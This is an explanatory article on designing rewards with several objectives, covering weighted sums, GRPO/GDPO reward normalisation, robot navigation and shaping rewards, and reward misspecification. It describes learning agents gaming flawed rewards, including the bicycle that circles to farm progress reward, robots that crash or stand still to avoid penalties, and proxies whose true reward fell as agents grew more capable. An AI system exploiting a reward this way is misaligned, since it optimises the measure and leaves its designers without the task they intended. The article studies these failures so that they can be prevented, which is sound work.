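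No weight on travel time selects A alone, because the second half of the trip yields more prize per minute than the first. The 4 minutes for A yield 1 unit per minute, and the 4 extra minutes for B yield 1.25. Any weight low enough to make the drive to A worthwhile therefore also makes it worthwhile to go on to B. On a graph of prize against travel time, a straight line from the depot to the plan that visits both A and B passes through a prize of 4.5 at 4 minutes. A alone lies half a unit below that line. If A's prize were 5 and B's were 4, A alone would lie above the line, and every weight between 1 and 1.25 would select it.

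The same holds for any trade-off curve with a dent in it. In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) argue geometrically that varying the weights reaches all parts of the curve only when the curve is convex, meaning here that it bulges towards better outcomes everywhere. On the van's graph, all points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope *w*. Raising the score slides this line upwards, and the highest-scoring plan is the last one the line touches, which is never a point inside a dent.

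Cordone proves in *Decision Methods and Models* that if every weight is positive, the solution with the highest weighted sum always lies on the trade-off curve. If another solution were at least as good on every objective and better on one, its sum would be higher. A designer with positive weights and a perfect optimiser will therefore never get a wasteful plan, but some efficient plans will be out of reach.

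In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued that reinforcement learning systems should produce a set of policies that approximates the whole curve. They published three test problems with known curves, so that researchers can check what a method misses. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared several algorithms in environments with discrete actions and reported that functions that combine several objectives into one number still often approximate the curve poorly.

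Whether the missing plans matter depends on what people want. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company choosing between a site with one mineral, a site with another, and a site with both. Suppose the first site yields 10 tonnes of one mineral, the second yields 10 tonnes of the other, and the mixed site yields 4 tonnes of each. With weights that add up to 1, the mixed site always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. A company that sells everything at fixed market prices and cares only about revenue loses nothing by ignoring the mixed site. An owner who wants to keep two clients partly satisfied might sensibly choose it, but a weighted sum of the yields can't express that preference.

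David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising a single-number reward is enough to produce intelligence, and that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) accept that it can, but object that no linear weighting favours solutions in the dents. A constraint such as a cap on travel or a prize quota can select A alone.

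### The average day and the single day

A van can follow different plans on different days. If it serves A and B on half the days and stays at the depot on the others, it averages 4 minutes of travel and a prize of 4.5. Serving A alone every day takes the same 4 minutes and earns only 4, so the mixture is better on average. But no single day of the mixture matches A alone on both travel time and prize, because the van either travels for twice as long or earns nothing.

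Roijers and colleagues explain that such mixtures fill in the dents by making every average on the line between two neighbouring plans available. If randomising is acceptable, a designer therefore needs to find only the plans that some weight selects. But the two plans must be neighbours. For example, serving C one day in three and staying at the depot on the other days averages 4 minutes and a prize of 4, which is no better than A alone.

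The weighted sum still doesn't determine the mixture. A mixture's score is the average of its parts' scores, so it can never exceed the score of the better part. At a weight of 1.125, the "A and B" option and staying at the depot both score 0. Every mixture of the two also scores 0, so the designer has to set the proportion separately.

An agent can also produce the mixture without a coin toss, by alternating between choices. Roijers and colleagues adapt a 1982 example by White, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always choosing (1, 1) is on the trade-off curve if the agent must make the same choice every time. With a discount factor of 0.9, this collects 10 on each objective, while alternating between the other two choices collects about 15.8 on one and 14.2 on the other. A van could likewise serve A and B on alternate days.

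In some tasks, any such mixture is unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of choosing a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. Hayes and colleagues describe a policy for a dam that has some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir onto a nearby town, which would be unacceptable however good the policy's average results were.

These cases turn on the difference between the value of an average outcome and the average value of outcomes. If *G* is the outcome of one run, *E* stands for the average over runs, and *u* is the rule that turns an outcome into a value, the two quantities are

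- value of the average outcome: *u*(*E*[*G*])
- average value of the outcomes: *E*[*u*(*G*)]

Researchers call them scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. Suppose a contract pays the delivery firm 10 for a prize of at least 4 and nothing for less. If the contract applies to the average over a year, the mixture qualifies with an average of 4.5 and earns 10, the same as A alone. If it applies to each day, the mixture qualifies on only half the days and earns 5 on average, while A alone still earns 10. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with flexible hours can be late on some days and early on others, but one who is fined for every late arrival needs a route that is reliable each day.

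For a weighted sum the two quantities are always equal, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A weighted sum of prize and travel therefore produces the same ranking for a firm that cares about yearly totals and a firm that needs every day to go tolerably well. To express the second firm's preference, the designer would have to add a term for bad days or use a different rule.

A weighted sum of doses treats one dose of 50 like ten doses of 5, so it misses effects that depend on the period over which doses are judged. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) shows these effects in a month of shifts for three employees who work with toxic substances. An employee's dose depends on the task's toxicity and the employee's skill. On the most toxic task, the average daily dose is 17.5 for the most skilled employee, 28 for the next and 56 for the least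 skilled. The rule for a single day penalises doses above about 25, so on that rule alone, the most skilled employee should do this task every day. But after 30 days that employee has received about 525, and the rule for longer periods penalises totals above about 400. Mertens and colleagues find that judging each day, each month or the long-run average leads to different schedules, and that considering all three together leads to yet another.

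### Why a weight does not measure importance

The weight on an objective depends as much on the units as on how much the objective matters, though people often read it as a measure of importance alone. With *w* = 1 and travel in minutes, the best plan is A and B. If the travel data change to hours but the weight stays at 1, the van's 12-minute trip to C counts as only 0.2, and C becomes the best plan. A weight of 60 per hour restores the original choice. If the designer scales the two weights to add up to 1, each is 0.5 with travel in minutes, but the travel weight is about 0.98 with travel in hours, although the exchange rate is the same.

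The trap is harder to spot when software has to recommend an option without being given the user's weights. It may compare the options under all the weights that fit the user's past answers and recommend the one with the smallest worst-case loss. Wilson, in *On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling*, gives an example in which a change of units reverses the recommendation. Product 1 has a reputation score of 20 and a profit of €2 per unit, and Product 2 has a score of 44 and a profit of €1. The user has already said that a score of 20 with €2 is at least as good as a score of 24 with €1, so one euro is worth at least 4 points of reputation.

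If the weights must add up to 1, the weight on profit can be anything from 0.8 to 1. At 0.8, product 2 leads by 0.2 × 24 − 0.8 × 1 = 4. At 1, product 1 leads by 1. Choosing product 1 risks a loss of 4 and choosing product 2 risks a loss of 1, so the software recommends product 2.

In cents, the profits are 200 and 100, and the weight on profit can be anything from 1/26 to 1. At 1/26, product 2 leads by (25 × 24 − 100)/26, or about 19. At 1, product 1 leads by 100. The software now recommends product 1, although the products and the user's answer have not changed. Because the weights must add up to 1, their possible magnitudes differ between the two cases, which changes the size of the losses the software compares.

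Designers often try to avoid such problems by rescaling each term, for example so that the gap between its highest and lowest value is 1. Wilson points out that the scale then depends on which options are in the data, so adding a very poor one can change it. In the van example, prize and travel both range from 0 to 12, so equal weights after rescaling give an exchange rate of 1, and the best plan is to serve A and B. Now add a plan nobody would choose, in which the van serves C, drives on to position −12 and only then returns, for 24 minutes of travel. The range of travel doubles, the exchange rate falls to 0.5, and the best plan becomes serving C and returning directly.

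Terms that rise and fall together cause a different problem, because their sum can count the same thing twice even when each weight looks moderate. Suppose a reward deducts 0.6 for each minute of travel and another 0.6 for each unit of fuel, and the van burns one unit per minute. With either deduction alone, the best plan is C. With both, the reward deducts 1.2 per minute, and the best plan is to keep the van at the depot.

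Evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced solutions either. Das and Dennis trace this to the link between a weight and the slope of the trade-off curve. Suppose *T* minutes of travel can earn a prize of at most 10√*T*. The score 10√*T* − *wT* is highest where the slope of the prize curve equals *w*, which gives *T* = 25/*w*². Weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 then produce travel times of 25, 6.3, 2.8, 1.6 and 1 minute, so four of the five solutions fall in the bottom quarter of the range. In the three-customer example, the eleven weights from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 give C four times, A and B together twice, and the parked van five times.

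### Normalising several rewards for language models

Developers face the same questions of scale when they train a language model on several rewards, such as one for correct answers and one for short answers. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly training makes similar answers more or less likely.

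Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *GDPO* that dividing by the standard deviation can erase differences between rewards. Take two answers with total rewards *a* and *b*, where *b* is larger. The better answer is (*b* − *a*)/2 above the average, and the standard deviation is (*b* − *a*)/√2. Dividing the first by the second cancels *b* − *a*, so the better answer's advantage is always about 0.71. If the other answer meets no goals, an answer that meets two gets the same advantage as an answer that meets one. The training signal still reflects which answer is better, but no longer by how much.

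GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions. Before the rescaling, the answer that meets two goals gets 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.414, and the answer that meets one gets 0.707.

GDPO doesn't recover every difference that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues consider three answers, of which the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives each answer an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the normalised rewards, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), add up to zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward separately but not of their equally weighted sum.

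*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that answers questions about images, describes two further faults of dividing the total reward by its standard deviation. The reward with the largest scale dominates the calculation. If two rewards move in opposite directions, their total barely varies, so the division magnifies noise. With totals of 1, 1, 1 and 1.01, the last answer gets an advantage of 1.5, the same as if its total were 2.

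Separate normalisation puts the rewards on the same scale, but it also makes the exchange rate between them vary from question to question, even when the developer's weights stay the same. Suppose both weights are 1, and for one question 1 of 16 answers is correct and 8 of 16 have the right format. The standard deviation of the correctness reward is about half that of the format reward, so after normalisation being correct counts about twice as much as having the right format. If 8 of the 16 answers were correct instead, the two would count equally.

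Liu and colleagues measured modest gains from GDPO over GRPO in most of their tests. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, the model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and its share of outputs in the correct format was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. For the model with 3 billion parameters, the gains were 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct format. When the only change to GRPO was to leave out the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format.

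They also trained three models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). With each model tested on five sets of problems, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. GDPO was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. The largest difference in accuracy was on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO.

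Liu and colleagues found that lowering a weight had surprisingly little effect unless the reduction was large. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length for a 7-billion-parameter model. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers to AIME problems stayed within 1.3 percentage points of its level at a weight of 1. It rose clearly only at 0.25. They explain that the model first learns the easier objective, writing short answers, almost regardless of the weight.

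The exchange rate may also be part of the explanation. If we ignore normalisation, a short answer's expected reward is its chance of being correct plus the length weight *w*, while an overlong answer doesn't receive *w*. Writing at length therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of being correct by more than *w*, which is impossible at a weight of 1. The gain must exceed 50 percentage points at a weight of 0.5, and 25 at a weight of 0.25. If few problems offer a gain of more than 50 points, weights between 0.5 and 1 will produce much the same behaviour, just as a range of weights gave the van the same tour.

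Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers. Under this rule, a short answer's expected reward is its chance of being correct multiplied by 1 + *w*. At a weight of 1, a long answer is worthwhile if it more than doubles the chance of success, for example from 10% to 30%. Under the old rule, the short answer in this example would have had the higher expected reward. The new reward depends on whether an answer is both correct and short, which no weighted sum of the two measurements can express.

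Other researchers have since adopted or modified GDPO. *C-MORAL* (2026) applies it to molecule design and reports that the final rescaling across the batch is important for stable training. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between the rewards. *SAW* (2026) changes the weights by stage of training, after observing that with equal weights in a tool-calling task, the correctness reward levels off early while the format reward keeps changing. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts weight away from objectives the model has already mastered. When weights change during training, a developer cannot tell from the first or last set how much accuracy the finished model gives up for shorter answers, and has to measure accuracy and length separately.

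## Robot navigation: reaching the goal, avoiding obstacles and saving time

A robot that drives to a goal faces the same kind of conflict as the delivery van, because the shortest route often runs close to obstacles. The usual reward for this task is a weighted sum of four terms:

- a bonus *G* for reaching the goal
- a penalty *K* for a collision
- a cost *c* for every step
- a reward for progress, typically proportional to how much closer the robot has come to the goal in that step

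The bonus rewards the robot for reaching the goal, the obstacle penalty discourages collisions, and the per-step penalty favours faster routes. The progress term is mainly reward shaping, which guides the robot while it is still learning to find the goal.

### How much risk the weights accept

Suppose for now that there is no progress term and that arrival and collision both end the run. The robot can take a safe path, or a path that is 20 steps shorter but ends at a narrow doorway where it crashes with probability *q*. If the short path takes *n* steps, the average returns are

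- short path: (1 − *q*)*G* − *qK* − *cn*
- safe path: *G* − *c*(*n* + 20)

and the short path scores higher when

20*c* > *q*(*G* + *K*)

A robot that crashes loses the goal bonus *G* as well as incurring the crash penalty *K*, so the two are added together. With *c* at 0.1 and *G* at 10, saving 20 steps is worth 2 points. The robot therefore accepts a crash risk of up to 2/20, or 10%, when *K* is 10, and up to 2/110, or 1.8%, when *K* is 100. If the doorway came at the start of the path, a crash would also avoid the remaining step penalties, so the robot would accept slightly more risk.

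A designer who finds 10% too high may raise the penalty, but a high penalty can stop the robot from moving. Without a step cost, standing still scores 0, as skipping a customer does in the routing competition. By the same calculation, an attempt is better only if the crash risk *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *K*), which is about 9% when *K* is 100. An untrained robot crashes far more often than that, so until it improves, its best policy is to stand still, which gives it no practice at doorways.

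With a step penalty, a robot loses points by standing still. If a run lasts at most 350 steps, a robot that never moves loses 35 points. If the path to the goal takes 50 steps and *K* is 100, attempting it has a higher expected reward than standing still for any crash risk below (10 + 30)/110, or 36%. This gets the robot moving, but the robot will also try a passage with a one-in-three chance of a crash when it has no safer route. A hospital would probably want it to stop and call for help, but under this reward stopping loses the same 35 points as never moving.

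Early in training, when the robot cannot yet find the goal, the step penalty *c* can also make crashing score better than wandering. The robot loses 100 points if it wanders for 1,000 steps, but only 10 if it drives straight into the nearest wall and the collision penalty *K* is 10. To make wandering score better, the designer has to set *K* above *c* times the maximum number of steps in a run.

The table gives all three thresholds for *G* = 10 and *c* = 0.1, except that the third column assumes no step cost.

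| Collision penalty *K* | Highest risk accepted to save 20 steps | Highest risk at which trying beats standing still | Steps of wandering that cost as much as a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 100 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 10,000 |

Discounting changes these figures, especially those in the last column. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to just under 10 instead of 100, because the later steps are heavily discounted. Wandering is then about as bad as an immediate crash when *K* is 10. A designer who copies *G*, *K* and *c* from a published study but uses a different discount factor will get different exchange rates.

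### An experiment with the step cost

Quiñones-Ramírez, Ríos-Martínez and Uc-Cetina (2023), in *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning*, compared rewards with and without a step cost on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot. The robot had a depth camera and knew the distance and direction of its goal. Both rewards gave 10 for arriving and −10 for a collision. Under the first, each step also earned

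(*v* − *k*|*w*|) cos θ

where *v* is the forward speed, *w* is the turning rate, θ is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the goal, and *k* is a constant that keeps the penalty for turning small. Apart from the turning penalty, this is a progress term, because *v* cos θ is the speed at which the distance to the goal shrinks. The second reward subtracted the top speed, 0.4, at every step, which amounts to a step cost of 0.4.

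In 1,000 test runs of at most 250 steps, the robot trained with the step cost reached the goal 96.9% of the time and took 79 steps on average, compared with 67.9% and 173 steps for the robot trained without it. The likely reason is that a slow trip earns about as much progress reward as a fast one, so without a step cost only discounting favours speed. From unfamiliar starting points, the robots reached the goal in only 35.5% and 22.6% of runs, respectively.

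By the first threshold, a robot with a step penalty of 0.4 and *G* and *K* at 10 should accept a crash risk of about 40% to save 20 steps. The test could not show whether this robot did, because the researchers had switched off collision detection to let it continue after touching an obstacle.

This reward also falls far short of the third threshold. Twenty-five steps without progress carry the same total penalty as a crash, and a training run could last 350 steps. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues report that the robots mostly crashed quickly during training, but the robot with the step penalty still learned to reach the goal. The training room was only 6 metres wide, coming within 0.8 metres of the goal counted as arriving, and training lasted 25,000 runs, so the robot probably reached the goal by accident often enough to learn that arriving was better than crashing. The threshold compares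 two poor policies, and it matters most when the robot rarely finds a good one by chance.

The same study did count collisions in a simpler task, where the robot only had to keep driving without hitting anything. One reward gave 0.1 for every step, and the other gave the forward speed minus the turning rate, up to 0.4 per step. Both deducted 10 for a collision. In 600 test runs that started close to obstacles, the robot trained with the first reward crashed in 43.2% and the robot trained with the second crashed in 74.8%. A collision cancels 100 steps of driving under the first reward but only 25 steps at full speed under the second. The second robot drove fast and hardly turned, which earned the most reward per step, whereas a sharp turn away from an obstacle earned less than zero.

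### How a progress term can reward going in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known failure of a progress term. A program had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

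Over any run, the distance a robot moves towards the goal equals its net progress plus the distance it moves away. Rewarding only movement towards the goal is therefore the same as rewarding net progress and adding a bonus, at the same rate per metre, for moving away.

Suppose a robot moves 0.25 metres per step, earns 1 point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses 0.1 points per step, with no extra penalty for moving away. Going one metre forward and one metre back takes 8 steps, so the robot earns 1 point, loses 0.8 and gains 0.2 overall. If runs have a time limit, the robot can repeat this until just before the end, then drive to the goal and collect the bonus as well.

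Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give an example in which a bicycle receives −1 for every move, 100 for reaching the goal, and a shaping reward of 3 for each move to the right. A move right therefore earns 2 and a move left earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting or a time limit, the bicycle can earn more than 100 by moving back and forth without ever reaching the goal. Deducting 3 for each move to the left fixes this, because a round trip then earns −2, as it did without shaping.

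### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule for shaping with a potential Φ, such as minus the hospital robot's distance to the ward. A move from situation *s* to situation *s*′ earns the extra reward

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other transformation can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the task.

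The core of the proof is that the intermediate potentials cancel. In a run of three steps from *s*₀ to *s*₃, the discounted shaping rewards are

- first step: γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(*s*₃) − γ²Φ(*s*₂)

The first part of each line cancels the second part of the next, which leaves γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀). For a run of *n* steps, the total is

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

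The starting situation does not depend on the policy, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out, so −Φ(*s*₀) is the same for every policy. If the other term disappears or is also the same for every policy, shaping cannot change how the policies rank. This holds however the robot's moves turn out, so the designer does not need to know how the environment works.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the remaining conditions, which concern the term for the end of the run. If runs never end, γ must be below 1 and the potential must stay within fixed limits, so that γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) shrinks to zero. If runs do end, the usual rule is to set the potential to zero in every situation where they can end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same condition. Klassen adds that,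 without discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end.

Designers can easily break the rule about endings by accident. Suppose there is no discounting, the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and the robot starts 10 metres away. A robot that reaches the goal collects 10 points of shaping reward. If the designer leaves the potential unchanged at a crash, a robot that crashes 4 metres from the goal, where the potential is −4, collects only 6 points, and one that crashes after a single metre collects only 1. The shaping therefore adds a collision penalty that is largest for early crashes. To satisfy the theorem, the designer must give the crash a potential of zero, so a robot that hits the wall 4 metres from the goal earns 4 points of shaping reward on that step. This brings its total back to 10 and leaves *K* as the only penalty for crashing, although rewarding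 the step looks absurd. A designer may prefer to keep the extra penalty, but should then include it when working out how much collision risk the reward makes worthwhile.

A potential can also reward useless steps. With the same potential and a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stands still 10 metres from the goal earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step, enough to cancel a step penalty of 0.1. Bahrpeyma warns against concluding from the theorem that loops earn no shaping reward, since single steps in a loop can earn some. The theorem rules out a higher total. Over an endless run, the robot that never moves collects 10 points of discounted shaping reward, the same as the robot that drives to the goal.

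The theorem also leaves open how fast the robot learns. For Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each situation, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the initial estimates. A good potential is therefore a good initial estimate of the return from each situation. Klassen gives the example of a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes as intended 80% of the time. A sensible potential is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. A poor estimate doesn't change which policy is best, but the robot has to correct it as it learns.

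Designers can change the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if each step uses the old potential for the situation the robot leaves and the new one for the situation it enters. Bahrpeyma cautions that this result does not by itself cover programs that store past experience and recompute the rewards later, as many modern ones do.

### Speed and crashes on a racetrack

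An early controlled comparison shows how much the choice of extra reward can matter in practice. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, trained simulated cars of one-tenth scale to drive around a track with three or four randomly placed obstacles. A conventional path follower steered along a precomputed racing line, and a neural network adjusted the steering. Every reward gave 1 for completing a lap and −1 for a crash. The rewards differed in what each step in between earned:

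- nothing
- progress along the track, worth 0.5 over a full lap
- speed along a reference line, minus a small penalty for straying from it
- a penalty for steering

The reference line for progress and speed was either the centre of the track or the path with the least curvature, which is a fast racing line. Evans and colleagues tested each car over 1,000 laps with obstacles.

| Extra reward | Lap time, no obstacles (s) | Lap time, obstacles (s) | Laps completed, obstacles |
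|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 11.1 | 99.8% |
| Progress, centre line | 8.5 | 10.0 | 95.8% |
| Progress, least curvature | 9.6 | 9.9 | 98.3% |
| Speed, centre line | 9.5 | 9.4 | 99.9% |
| Speed, least curvature | 8.5 | 8.8 | 94.3% |
| Steering penalty | 9.8 | 10.2 | 97.0% |

The fastest car around obstacles failed to finish 57 laps in 1,000, while the car without a racing reward failed to finish 2 and took 2.3 seconds longer per lap. The car rewarded for speed along the centre line was faster than the car without a racing reward and crashed no more often. It also had a better lap time and crash rate than the cars trained with either progress reward or the steering penalty. Of the rewards in the table, only the two speed rewards lie on the trade-off curve, and they differ only in the reference line. Moving from the centre line to the line of least curvature saves 0.6 seconds per lap but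 adds 5.6 crashes per hundred laps. That is about 11 seconds saved for each extra crash, which is not worthwhile if a crash ends the race.

The ranking also depended on whether the track had obstacles. Rewarding progress along the centre line gave the joint fastest lap on an empty track, but ranked fourth of the six rewards for speed on a track with obstacles. A designer who compared the rewards only on an empty track would have learned little about how the cars drive around obstacles.

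Discounting makes both the progress reward and the speed reward favour fast laps, because progress now is worth more than the same progress later. Without discounting, a full lap would earn 0.5 under the progress reward however long it took. The total speed reward for a lap would also be the same at any pace, apart from the small penalty for straying, because speed added up over time is distance.

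Evans and colleagues used one track and tuned the weights for each reward by hand to achieve a high completion rate. The gap between 94.3% and 99.8% is too large to be due to chance over 1,000 test laps, but another round of tuning or training might have changed the ranking of the rewards, particularly those in the middle of the table.

### A robot arm that keeps its distance

If a designer writes caution as a potential, the robot loses reward when it comes close to an obstacle and regains it when it moves away. The two cancel, so the best policy passes as close to obstacles as before. A designer who wants the robot to keep a wider margin has to change which policy is best, and so has to give up the shaping theorem's guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

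Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, did this deliberately. A simulated Franka Panda arm had to move its tip to a goal behind two pillars, each with a radius of 3 cm during training. The control program knew the tip's position and speed and the position of the goal, but received no information about the pillars, which also drifted by up to 15 mm. It could learn about them only through the reward. With distances in metres, the main terms for each step were

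- −*d*, where *d* is the distance to the goal after the step
- −0.05 as a step cost
- +5 on arrival, within 3 cm of the goal
- +1 per metre of approach, and nothing for retreat
- −0.2 while the tip is inside a pillar
- a proximity penalty that rises from 0 at 8 cm from a pillar's surface to 1.5 at the surface

Two smaller terms penalised uneven speed and rising above the pillars. The proximity penalty comes from an older planning method called an artificial potential field. It is based on the tip's current position rather than the difference in potential between two positions, so moving away does not cancel the penalty already received.

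The progress term has the same flaw as the bicycle reward, because it rewards approaching the goal but does not penalise retreating. Here, however, the other terms remove the incentive to loop. The tip moves at most 5 cm per step, so one step back and one step forward earn at most 0.05, while the step penalty for the two is 0.10. The distance term cancels even the 0.05. If the tip backs away from 20 cm to 25 cm, the distance term deducts 0.05 more for that step than if the tip had stayed, and the return earns the same 0.05. The same holds for longer loops, because an approach step never earns more than the distance term deducted one step earlier. Moving back and forth therefore scores no better than waiting at the nearest point, and waiting loses at least 0.08 per step, while arriving earns 5.

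This protection depends on the weights. If the reward for progress were more than 1 point per metre, stepping back and returning would score higher than waiting. Above about 4 points per metre, the tip could gain reward overall from round trips just outside the goal, although the bonus for arriving would still be worth more until the weight rose further. A designer who copied the progress term into a reward without the distance term or the step cost would reintroduce the bicycle's problem.

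Hao trained arms with and without various reward terms, then tested them on pillars thicker than any in training. The table gives the average clearance at the pillar radius used in training and the share of runs in which the tip reached the goal without touching a pillar. The first three rows are averages over 30 separately trained arms, and the last two over 10.

| Reward | Clearance (mm) | Radius 3 cm | Radius 4 cm | Radius 5.5 cm |
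|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.9 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Without the progress term | 45.8 | 93.7% | 93.7% | 88.3% |
| Without the proximity and height penalties | 9.6 | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Same, with a collision penalty of 5 | 9.9 | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Same, with a collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |

Removing the progress term made almost no difference, probably because the distance term already guides the arm toward the goal. The proximity penalty made little difference at the training radius but a very large one for thicker pillars. Another test ruled out the height penalty as the cause. Without the proximity penalty, a path that misses a pillar by a millimetre scores as well as one of equal length that misses it by 5 cm. Each step lowers the score, so the best path runs close to the pillar's surface and fails when the pillar is thicker.

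A larger collision penalty was a poor substitute even at 50 times its original size. The penalty has no effect on a path that never touches a pillar, so it trains the arm to avoid the range over which the pillars drift, but not to keep any farther away. Only 2 of the 10 arms trained with a penalty of 10 succeeded in at least half their runs at the largest radius, compared with all 30 arms trained with the full reward. Hao did not test penalties above 10.

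The original penalty of 0.2 was also very low. A collision did not end the run, so the arm could still earn the arrival bonus. At 15 cm from the goal, the arm loses 0.15 for distance and 0.05 for time with each extra step, the same total as for a step inside a pillar. Hao had first tried ending the run at a collision, but without the proximity penalty the collision rate then rose to 100% during training. The third threshold may explain this. The arm would have lost 35 points, before discounting, over a hundred steps at 30 cm from the goal, so until it found the goal, crashing immediately would have been the better choice even with a penalty of 10.

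Missing information about the pillars was not the main cause of the collisions. When Hao trained arms that received the pillars' positions and the distance to their surfaces, those without the proximity penalty still hit a pillar in 83.1% of runs at the largest radius. Two other learning algorithms gave similar results for thick pillars. At the training radius, though, the arms without the penalty had higher safe success rates with both algorithms (99.2% against 85.5% and 100% against 88.7%). With each algorithm, 2 of the 20 arms trained with the penalty had failed to learn to reach the goal reliably.

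The larger clearance made the path about 19% longer, and the amount of clearance depended on the weight of the proximity penalty. When Hao halved the weight, the clearance fell to 25 mm and the collision rate at the largest radius rose from about 6% to 43%. Doubling the weight increased the clearance to 68 mm and reduced the collision rate to 1.4%, but 3 of the 10 arms almost never reached the goal. They may have learned to stay away from the pillars before they found a way past them, like a robot that stands still because its collision penalty is too high.

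## Wrong weights, poor measurements and missing objectives

Even when every reward term measures something the designer cares about, a small change in a weight can switch the best plan. A reward can also measure the wrong thing or leave out something that matters. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguished three forms of misspecification:

- **wrong weights:** the proxy includes the right objectives but trades them at the wrong rate
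- **a poor stand-in:** the proxy uses a quantity that does not match the concept it should measure
- **too narrow a scope:** the proxy measures the right quantity, but only in some of the places or at some of the times that matter

A delivery firm could make any of these mistakes about punctuality. It could deduct 1 point for each late minute when the harm to customers justifies 3. It could reward the vans' average speed instead of punctual arrival. Or it could record lateness only in the city centre, so that a planner could raise the score by delaying suburban deliveries. The firm can correct the wrong weight by changing the number, but no weight will make average speed a measure of punctuality, because a van that drives fast to the wrong street can still be late.

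### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks and compared each with a "true" reward that they kept out of training. In the traffic task, a program controlled a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID task, the program tightened or relaxed social distancing in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, the program gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The last task was Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies.

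The researchers then made the programs more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In some tasks they also trained the programs for longer, allowed more precise actions, or provided better information by testing more of the population for the virus.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Form | True reward fell | Abrupt switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
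| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewarded average speed instead of short commutes | Stand-in | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measured speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalised harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | Ignored political cost | Stand-in | Yes | Yes |
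| Riverraid | Gave smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added a penalty for shooting | Stand-in | No | No |
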